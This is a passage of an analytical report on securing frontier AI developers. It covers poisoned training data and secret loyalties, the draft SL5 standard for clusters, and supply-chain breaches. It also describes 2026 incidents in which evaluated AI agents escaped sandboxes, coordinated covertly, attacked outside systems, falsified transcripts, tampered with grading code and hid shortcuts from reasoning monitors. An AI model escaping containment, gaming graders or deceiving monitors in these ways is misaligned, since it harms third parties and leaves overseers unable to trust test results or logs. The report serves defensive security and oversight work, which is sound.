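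Opinions about detection depend partly on how much an auditor would have to search. Lamerton and Roger argue that testing every combination of principal and condition would take too many resources. But the list of likely principals may be fairly short, mainly political leaders, company executives and staff with access to training. In their results, knowing the name alone helped somewhat. When asked directly about the right politician, the three main models showed the loyalty in 10–17% of answers, while untampered models never did. At 10%, an auditor would have about a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 independent tries. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data with more ordinary data, the rate fell to 3% or less, so a careful attacker might still escape detection.

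Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. This should help unless an attacker has corrupted all of them.

Strict control over who can change post-training data is worthwhile now, even if sophisticated secret loyalties never appear, because it also protects against simple backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker might use the same methods to create either, with the result depending on how capable the model is. The case for audits aimed specifically at scheming models is more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to fund research into detecting subversion, which seems reasonable because black-box audits did badly against even a narrow loyalty.

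### What tampering does to alignment assurance

A developer can test a tampered model accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion if none of the tests include the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, and they never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line tasks. Those results correctly describe the models when the trigger is absent, but a developer would be wrong to assume that they behave the same way when it appears. Running 10,000 tests without the trigger instead of 100 would not correct that mistake.

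Developers also base their confidence in a model on how they trained it, as Anthropic did in part with Opus 4.6. This reasoning depends on the company knowing what the model learned from. Poisoned data can undermine both the reasoning and the tests, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it seems.

Poisoned data can affect more than one model. Several models may share the same pretraining, and a tampered model that writes training data could pass its behaviour on to a successor. A developer that discovered the poisoned data would have to find out which models it had affected, then replace and retest them. Good provenance records would narrow the search. Without them, the developer might not know which earlier models were safe to go back to.

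## Compute clusters and suppliers

Someone who takes control of a compute cluster can harm most of what a frontier developer owns, because training, research experiments, many tests and inference (running a finished model) all happen there. Depending on the permissions they gained, an intruder could copy the weights, alter a training run, read research code, change test results or switch the machines off. The cluster therefore ranks high in a criticality analysis, whether the developer's goal is to keep secrets or to know that a model is safe. In an attack tree, many branches share the step of taking control of the cluster, so an attacker who has completed it once can pursue several goals.

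How far a compromise spreads depends on how the developer divides the cluster. If each job can reach only its own data, as Google advises, an intruder who compromises one job gets little beyond that job's data. But someone who controls the software that assigns jobs to machines, or a component inside every machine, can bypass those divisions.

### The attacker behind the SL5 draft

The most detailed public plan for protecting a cluster is version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier. Contributors included senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into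 effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare.

The draft assumes an OC5 attacker on RAND's scale, which is a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. It is meant mainly for companies whose models are close to doing AI research without people. Thiergart and colleagues think such models could improve AI very quickly, which would give states a strong reason to steal them or to stop a rival from having them. A state that wants to stop a rival might settle for sabotaging the cluster. Each company decides which of its models are capable enough to need this protection, and the draft calls these "covered models".

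### The isolated network and the weight enclaves

Under the draft, a company develops, trains and internally uses covered models on a network with no outside connections. The network can span several sites, including city offices, if encrypted links join them. Each link needs two encryption devices in a row, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

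Isolation blocks intruders from coming in over the internet and makes anything stolen hard to send out. But researchers could not install a package, download a dataset or use an outside service directly from a machine on this network, because all outside material must first pass through the same staging area as training data. The network also has no publicly accessible parts, so a company could not serve a covered model to customers from it.

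The network contains the weight enclaves, which hold every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, inference and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). Only code that the company has tested, approved and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. These rules protect the weights against alteration as well as theft. They would make work harder for interpretability researchers, who often run code, look at the result and then change the code. Their findings can be evidence about whether a model is safe, so strict protection of the weights could slow safety checks.

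Outside the enclaves, AI models can write and run experiments without full human review, as long as the experiments stay in confined environments with few privileges.

The last defence against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It works even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues say each company should set the limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

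Legitimate output has to fit under the same limit. One megabit per second, the speed in the earlier example, is enough for about 30,000 tokens of uncompressed text per second, or the output of some 300 AI agents writing 100 tokens per second each. A company that has automated its research might want to run many more agents. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results inside the enclave, or having the strongest model send out only a high-level plan for weaker models outside to follow. They also suggest removing the model's written reasoning before its answers leave. Any monitor that reads the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave.

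The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If they are not, the company needs another defence. The limit also does not protect against tampering, which depends on what enters the enclave.

### Training across several sites

The limit on outgoing data could end geographically distributed training, in which data centres in different places train the same model. Each site usually calculates a gradient, which determines how each weight should change, and shares it with the others. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so without compression it is about as large as the model. A connection too slow for stealing the weights is therefore also too slow for exchanging gradients, which the sites have to do many times during training.

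The draft requires each enclave to be in a single facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Transfers above the limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks. Thiergart and colleagues say distributed training may be infeasible under these rules or may need very different methods. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites exchange gradients once a day by physical delivery. The rules would constrain a developer most if its largest training runs needed more chips or electricity than one site could supply.

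Thiergart and colleagues are not sure the restriction is necessary. They ask for evidence on whether a long-distance connection could withstand attacks by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and for ideas about distributed training if it could not.

### Protection inside the chips

The chips that train and run large models are called accelerators. They sit in servers controlled by an ordinary processor, the host, and an intruder who takes over the host may be able to read the weights from an accelerator's memory. The draft calls for accelerators that protect the weights even if the host is compromised. Data would arrive encrypted, and the accelerator would block the host from its memory before decrypting anything. It would encrypt the results before restoring the host's access.

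Accelerators would also encrypt what they send one another and run only signed code. Each would use a secret key installed at the factory to prove its identity and show which firmware (built-in software) it had started with. They would need physical protection too, because the model weights have to be unencrypted while the chip is calculating.

Current products fall short of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, memory isolation and the checks on code depend on a protected area of the host's processor. Commercial chipmakers also do not design against physical attacks.

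An attacker limited to approved operations might still leak data by combining several harmless ones. Firmware that checks whether operations run in an approved order, an idea from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, might prevent this. Alternatively, a developer could allow only larger blocks of operations that it has already verified as a whole. This wouldn't require a chipmaker's help, but it might make the developer's systems more complicated. Either remedy would probably delay researchers who wanted to try a new kind of calculation.

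Security features have to be part of a chip's design before manufacturing starts, so developers need to ask for them years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They also warn that someone who altered a chip during manufacture could bypass all its other protections. The draft tells companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. These tests would catch a broken feature more easily than a well-hidden backdoor.

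### Buildings and the goals they serve

Every machine on the isolated network, and every place where staff use it, must be in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. A Red Zone has soundproofing, intrusion alarms, and entrances with two interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing are banned.

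Red Zones also have shielding against side-channel attacks that use radio emissions. Racks that process covered models need a second layer, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions whether this full specification is needed and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

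The building rules depend on whether the company is guarding only weights and keys, or also guarding against sabotage, stolen insights and autonomous models. Thiergart and colleagues do not say which rules go with which goal. Soundproofing probably matters more for the wider goal, because a researcher can describe an insight aloud but can't leak terabytes of weights by talking. Shielding matters for both because it protects keys from eavesdroppers. The draft also mentions that an advanced model might send messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions, which shielding could stop.

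This version has no measures specific to misaligned models and relies on its defences against states to restrain them. That is reasonable for a model that tries to copy itself out, because the limit on outgoing data applies regardless of who is sending it. It is less convincing for a model that sabotages research. The draft lets covered models write and run experiments, so such a model could do its assigned work badly without having to break in anywhere.

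### Staff vetting

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to covered models and security systems. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

| Level | Additional checks and monitoring | Additional obligations |
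|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Standard confidentiality agreement; acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and referees | Notice of travel; acceptance that some actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving |

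These checks protect against spies, bribery and extortion. Any operation on the weights also needs two people's approval, and at least one of them must be at SenL-5. The draft relies on this rule partly because vetting will probably miss some people.

The rule on entering Red Zones would make the system much more expensive. Only people at SenL-5 may enter unescorted, and they must be in pairs. Since staff can use the isolated network only from a Red Zone, a researcher at SenL-4 would apparently need a SenL-5 escort for the whole working day. The company would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting or employ many SenL-5 escorts. Either option would be hard to reconcile with keeping SenL-5 for a small group of custodians.

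A private company also cannot investigate people the way a government can. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5, or whether companies would need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. They also don't know how to apply equivalent checks to foreign citizens and overseas offices, or how much monitoring privacy law would permit in California and Illinois.

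### What a compromised supplier can reach

For suppliers, the draft mostly refers companies to existing NIST guidance. A company should keep an inventory of its suppliers, assess them continuously and pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors. It should inspect critical hardware with X-rays and electrical tests, and rebuild a component itself if no supplier is safe enough. The draft also recommends several sources for critical parts "where feasible", which may be hard for accelerators because few companies make them. These measures reduce the chance that one supplier's failure will affect the whole cluster, but they slow purchasing and limit what researchers can use.

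Software has many more suppliers, most of whom the developer has never dealt with. Programmers build on packages that other people maintain, and those packages depend on further packages. When someone compromises a package, the malicious code runs with the permissions of whoever installs it, so the harm depends on where they install it. The code may reach passwords and source code on a laptop, or the weights on a machine in an enclave.

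AI developers also download models and datasets. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) explains that some model files can run code when loaded, and that attackers can forge records of a file's origin. The paper proposes an automatic check before anything enters training, fine-tuning or deployment. The check would compare signed statements about a file's origin with a checksum of its contents, reject unsafe formats and scan for malicious code. It would quarantine an unsigned file in a format that can run code, and record what was missing.

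This would also help a developer defend its claims about a model by showing which code and data went into training. But Tan and colleagues have published only the design and a plan for testing it, and they say that scanning cannot reliably detect a subtle backdoor. A valid signature shows who vouched for a file, but that person may have been deceived or hacked.

### Incidents in 2026

OpenAI has confirmed one compromise of this kind. According to *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malicious code in a widely used open-source library reached two employees' devices. From there, the attackers got into some of the company's source code repositories and took a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its apps, which an attacker could have used to make a fake app look genuine. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told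 Mac users to update by 12 June. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, production systems or intellectual property, or had altered its software.

OpenAI was already fixing the weakness. SecurityWeek reports that an attack in late March on Axios, another open-source library, had affected the material that OpenAI used to sign its Mac apps. The company responded by introducing new controls in stages, including a minimum age for packages, which gives others time to notice a malicious release. The two devices did not have the controls yet. OpenAI says they would have prevented the download.

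A contractor's suppliers can also put a developer at risk. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group had planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM. The code was online for only a few hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

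It is much less certain what the attackers learned about AI developers. According to Nolan, the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, which unconfirmed reports said might include customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). If the reports are right, a contractor's failure may have exposed several rivals' training methods at once, without anyone breaking into their clusters. The group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April reportedly used information from the Mercor breach.

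*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, using stolen access tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. Requiring a second person's approval gives little protection if an attacker can act as that person too. The SL5 draft's rule for operations on the weights has the same weakness unless the company protects the two approvers' credentials separately.

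Developers may share other contractors as well. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one outside firm was involved in security-testing incidents at all three companies. Each developer might rate such a firm as moderately important to its own work and overlook how much the whole industry depends on it.

SL5 would have helped only partly in these cases. Malicious code on an isolated network cannot easily send credentials to its author, and the enclaves would run only approved packages. But employees would still have ordinary laptops for email and other work, and contractors would still know things about their customers' projects.

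### Doubts about feasibility

Some advocates of SL5 have published serious doubts about whether developers can reach it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study of model weights, says that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and thinks they are unlikely without government support. Nevo proposes that the US government own them and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. The project would start with small pilot sites that could run models but not pretrain them, so even a successful pilot would not show that a company could train a frontier model under SL5.

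Software is another obstacle. Nevo notes that leading developers can have billions of lines of code, while the draft calls for an enclave to contain only the minimum, all of it tested and signed. Someone would have to work out which parts training needs, then repeat much of the testing whenever those parts changed.

*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the SL5 Task Force, says that on the current path companies will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research, which is the situation the draft is mainly for. Thiergart and colleagues report that OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. If OpenAI is right, SL5 could arrive too late even if the task force meets its target.

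Developers are still far from SL5. Anthropic disputes the reported RAND assessment that put it at or just below level 3, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Faisal notes that Anthropic's own August risk report excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks from the scope of its current safeguards. The company added that no frontier developer could yet meet that standard.

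Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. Under the draft, by contrast, a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify its Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this would give compared with government accreditation. A company that found full isolation too disruptive could adopt something weaker and still approve its own facility.

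## Evaluation systems and oversight tools

A developer can keep every intruder out of its cluster and still release a dangerous model if the tests it relied on were wrong. In 2026, the most serious published threats to evaluation systems and oversight tools came from the models being tested. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations, and some of OpenAI's also tried to tamper with the tests.

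### When a test result counts as evidence

A test result is sound evidence only if the developer tested the right model, kept the tasks and grading code private and unaltered, isolated the test environment, and kept a complete record.

| Condition | Example of a failure | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Right model | Someone replaces the weights after the test | Accurate, but for a different model |
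| Private, unaltered tasks and grading code | The model finds the answers, or someone edits the grading code | The score no longer measures the skill |
| Isolated environment | The model gets help from the internet or from other models | The score may be too high, and the model may harm outsiders |
| Complete record | Some runs or commands are missing | Nobody can check whether the other conditions held |

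Confirming that an evaluation tested the right model requires checking the model's setup as well as its file. Developers often measure dangerous skills with safeguards switched off, to find out the worst a model could do. A released product also has filters and standing instructions that change how it behaves. After its July incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked infrastructure during a cybersecurity test. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. Both rates may be accurate, but the lower one does not measure the risk at a company whose researchers use the model without them.

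### Tests that reached the outside world

The July incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran its models as agents in sandboxes, environments meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied it. The agents used this service to leave messages for one another, then exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

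According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even without the attack, the messages would have spoiled the measurement, because OpenAI meant to test agents working separately. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

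Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests run with Irregular, an outside partner. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open without either knowing. The models therefore didn't have to break out of the test environment to reach real systems. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour.

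Checking network connections before each run would probably have caught Anthropic's mistake but would not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's service. A hardened sandbox would have helped OpenAI, but it provides little protection if someone leaves it connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that from April the company prioritised strengthening its defences over other work, including research where necessary, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It limited access to model weights and blocked outgoing traffic from its clusters by default. The company says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties. They may have seemed less urgent to protect because a test environment made up of fictional companies holds little worth stealing.

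### Attacks on the tasks and the grading code

In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that its models had looked for secret information they could use to cheat. METR concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed more narrowly, and more at learning how the automated grader worked than at stealing the answers, which would make the grading code the main target.

To pass a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target system. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task without doing the work. But they expected the grader to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented that check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag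 alone, so the scores depended partly on the agents' mistaken belief about the grader.

The agents looked for ways to replace the target software with an easier version, change their transcripts or interfere with the grading. One of them replaced the stored copy of a trusted test program with its own file. Any later test that fetched the program could have received that file instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

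Faulty tasks contributed to this. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. They could also have distorted the score. A model that honestly solved half of all the tasks would score 72% instead of 50% if it also cheated on these 198.

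On 19 July, agents got further into OpenAI's own systems. Some used a recently published flaw to take over the machine running their sandbox and move to connected systems. In a separate run, agents using a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also took control of the service that manages the cluster. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that five agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code that day.

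Changed settings cast doubt on the results of any test that used them, but the developer can restore the settings and rerun those tests. Once a model has read the grading code, however, the developer may need to write a new test, especially if transcripts containing the code could end up in later training data. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and began rebuilding the cluster.

Weak grading can also affect the model, because developers use similar graders to reward models in training. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a hidden program had gained access to the original and copied it into its answer. The agent received a reward, which made it more likely to cheat again.

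To test what cheating during training can lead to, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked third parties and tampered with its own reward. The same model misbehaved less before this training. The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it doesn't show how much harm a few would do in an ordinary training run. But it suggests that protecting the grading code helps make a model safer, as well as making its test results more reliable.

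### What monitors and logs have to do

Logs are useful as evidence if they cover all the relevant activity, record it accurately and remain unaltered. Monitoring also depends on people acting on alerts. The 2026 incidents included failures of coverage, accuracy and response.

Anthropic and OpenAI both had gaps in their monitoring. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had concentrated on monitoring its staff's use of coding agents and paid less attention to research.

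Anthropic's first search for incidents was also incomplete. It covered about 141,000 runs and relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts with internet access. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had found this set while collecting transcripts for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but it depends on the scan detecting those signs and on the company's own model judging them correctly.

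The accuracy of OpenAI's records is harder to judge. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated by running a different command from the one they appeared to run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The stored logs may be unaltered but still misleading, if some of them recorded the command an agent appeared to run instead of the one the machine carried out.

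The slow response is better documented. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that it could continue. On 5 July, they found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the software service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance.

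Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. It made the connection on 20 July, after another alert. This was 23 days after the June alert and four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty environments as false alarms.

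### A loss of oversight without an attacker

Developers can also damage their own oversight by accident. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are useful only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. If training penalises a model for mentioning a shortcut, the model may learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which this appears to have happened. Google had meant to penalise shortcuts, but the penalty was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), these were the changes over the course of training:

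| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Features of the answers associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise reflects a real increase to 126. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would then have grown from about 11 to about 46. Someone who counted only the words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter.

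In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop. This is only one pair of small runs, but the result agrees with an earlier OpenAI paper, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. That paper found that models under enough pressure of this kind learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

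Other developers have made the same mistake. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in a fraction of its runs because of several misconfigurations. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. Traders Union's *OpenAI discloses accidental chain of thought grading affecting released AI models* reports that OpenAI found limited accidental chain-of-thought grading had affected released models.

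In each of these cases, the error was in the settings that determine what a model is rewarded for. Nobody edited a log or switched off a monitor, so a security team that guarded only those systems could miss the problem. The reward settings need some of the same protection as a monitor, such as a second person's approval for changes and an automatic check that the grader has no access to the model's reasoning.

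### Models that recognise a test

A test can meet all the security conditions and still give misleading results, because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Stricter access controls would not help, because nobody has breached a system.

Evaluation results can be wrong in either direction. A model might behave better than usual because it expects someone to check, or deliberately do badly to hide a skill. It might also behave worse than usual because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

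For its September assessment, Anthropic built a simulated version of one of its incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure could overstate the danger if these models would have stopped at a real target.

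The original incident is a reason to doubt that they would. Mythos 5 had also repeatedly and wrongly described its environment as a simulation. Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The hints made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but had little effect on its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Asking a model what it believes is an unreliable way to find out. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. In July, Anthropic largely accepted the models' statements that they thought they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs. The models' statements can also mislead monitors. Anthropic tested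 new monitors that read written reasoning, and these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Nothing in Anthropic's audits before release had led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. It has since added one, but says designing tests that represent real use is still an open research problem. Records of what models do in real use avoid part of this problem, which is another reason to keep them complete.

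### Isolation checks, separate grading and protected logs

After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to practices that Anthropic also follows. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that each task is solvable and, under close human supervision, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox.

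The model's instructions should state limits as commands, such as "You should not access the internet". The earlier instructions said Claude had no internet access, which became false when someone left the connection open. A command still applies after such a mistake. Testers should also monitor each run and end it if the model goes beyond its limits. These practices directly address Anthropic's own failures, but a partner's promise to check its network is weaker evidence than an inspection.

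OpenAI is moving risky code into separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network isolation. Its most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This might have changed the outcome in June, when responders let the test continue. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved that monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so the monitoring may not do as well against an unfamiliar one.

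Separate control of grading prevents the people or models being tested from changing their own scores. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent pilot of this approach, in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The encrypted test questions and model weights went into a secure enclave at Google. Both sides had already approved the code that would run there, using hardware attestation, in which a chip verifies the software it is running. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results of its run.

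The arrangement kept the questions secret from Google and the weights secret from AVERI. But the test consisted of prompts and answers, while ExploitGym gives agents many tools and long periods to work, so an equivalent enclave would have to contain far more software, with more flaws to find. Attestation also cannot show that customers will get the same model. Someone would have to check that by comparing a checksum of the tested weights with one from the released product.

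Control AU-9 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires organisations to protect logs from unauthorised access, change and deletion. Its optional additions include write-once media, storage on a physically separate system, and cryptography. One common cryptographic method gives each entry a checksum calculated from its own content and the previous entry's checksum. If someone changes an old entry, the later checksums no longer match. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the developer has to keep a recent checksum somewhere else.

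These measures protect an entry after the system has written it, but they do not ensure that the entry is accurate. To catch a falsified command, a developer needs a second record from a source that the agent does not control, such as the machine's operating system or the network. OpenAI is adding more sensors to its machines, which could provide this second record.

### Outside evaluators and what they may publish

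Outside evaluators can check a developer's account of its own tests. For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to resolve questions about the data and fill gaps in it. The evaluators received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' full reasoning, far too many to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

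OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how the company responded. METR therefore did not check OpenAI's account of what happened on 19 July. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but this is different from having an investigator publish a separate report.

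OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report beyond the basic terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. The report states at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This lets readers know whether the evaluators think an important finding is missing, even if they can't learn what it is.

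METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require such access after serious incidents.

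According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to go further by tracing misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judging whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents is closer to this kind of investigation. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

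Two later arrangements give evaluators access without waiting for an incident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

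Some redactions are reasonable, since publishing the grading code or test questions would spoil the test. A delay could matter more than a redaction if the finding is about a model the company is about to release.

Evaluators with longer access should find it easier to notice missing records, because they can see how a company normally keeps them. Their access also adds people an attacker could bribe or impersonate. Six outsiders with access like an employee's need the same vetting and monitoring as employees. Where outsiders only need to check results, read-only access to the logs and grading code would prevent someone who stole their credentials from changing either.

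## Which compromises are said to matter most

Published arguments differ on what a frontier developer should protect first. RAND concentrated on protecting weights in 2024, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added the protection of insights in 2026, and Banerjee and Aarne consider tampering the neglected problem. Each group gave reasons for studying one kind of compromise, which is weaker than comparing it with the others and finding it the worst. The safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest a fourth position, that the systems producing evidence about a model should be protected first, although neither company states it.

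### Weights first

RAND's first reason is that a thief who copies finished weights avoids needing the large amounts of computing and data used to train them. For GPT-4, RAND cites an estimate of thousands of GPU-years of computing (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year) and a rumour of more than 10 terabytes of training data.

RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to guard than the alternatives. Few people need to read the weights in full, but many need to know the model's architecture, including those looking for improvements and those making the model run faster. The architecture is also small enough for an engineer to memorise, and the developer never fully controls its training data.

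This second reason is about how well protection would work, not how much harm a compromise would do. A criticality analysis would leave it out, because being hard to defend doesn't make an asset less important. It could still help justify RAND's choice about what to spend on, since a company with limited resources has to consider both. But only the first reason can show that theft of weights is especially harmful.

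The first reason also weakens over time, because a stolen model gives a thief less of an advantage once rivals or open developers release something better. This objection is strongest for commercial value. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the release of a better model does not make the stolen one any safer.

RAND's study supports putting weights ahead of architecture and training data as things to keep secret. The study left out tampering, so it gives no basis for putting preventing theft ahead of preventing tampering.

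### Insights as well

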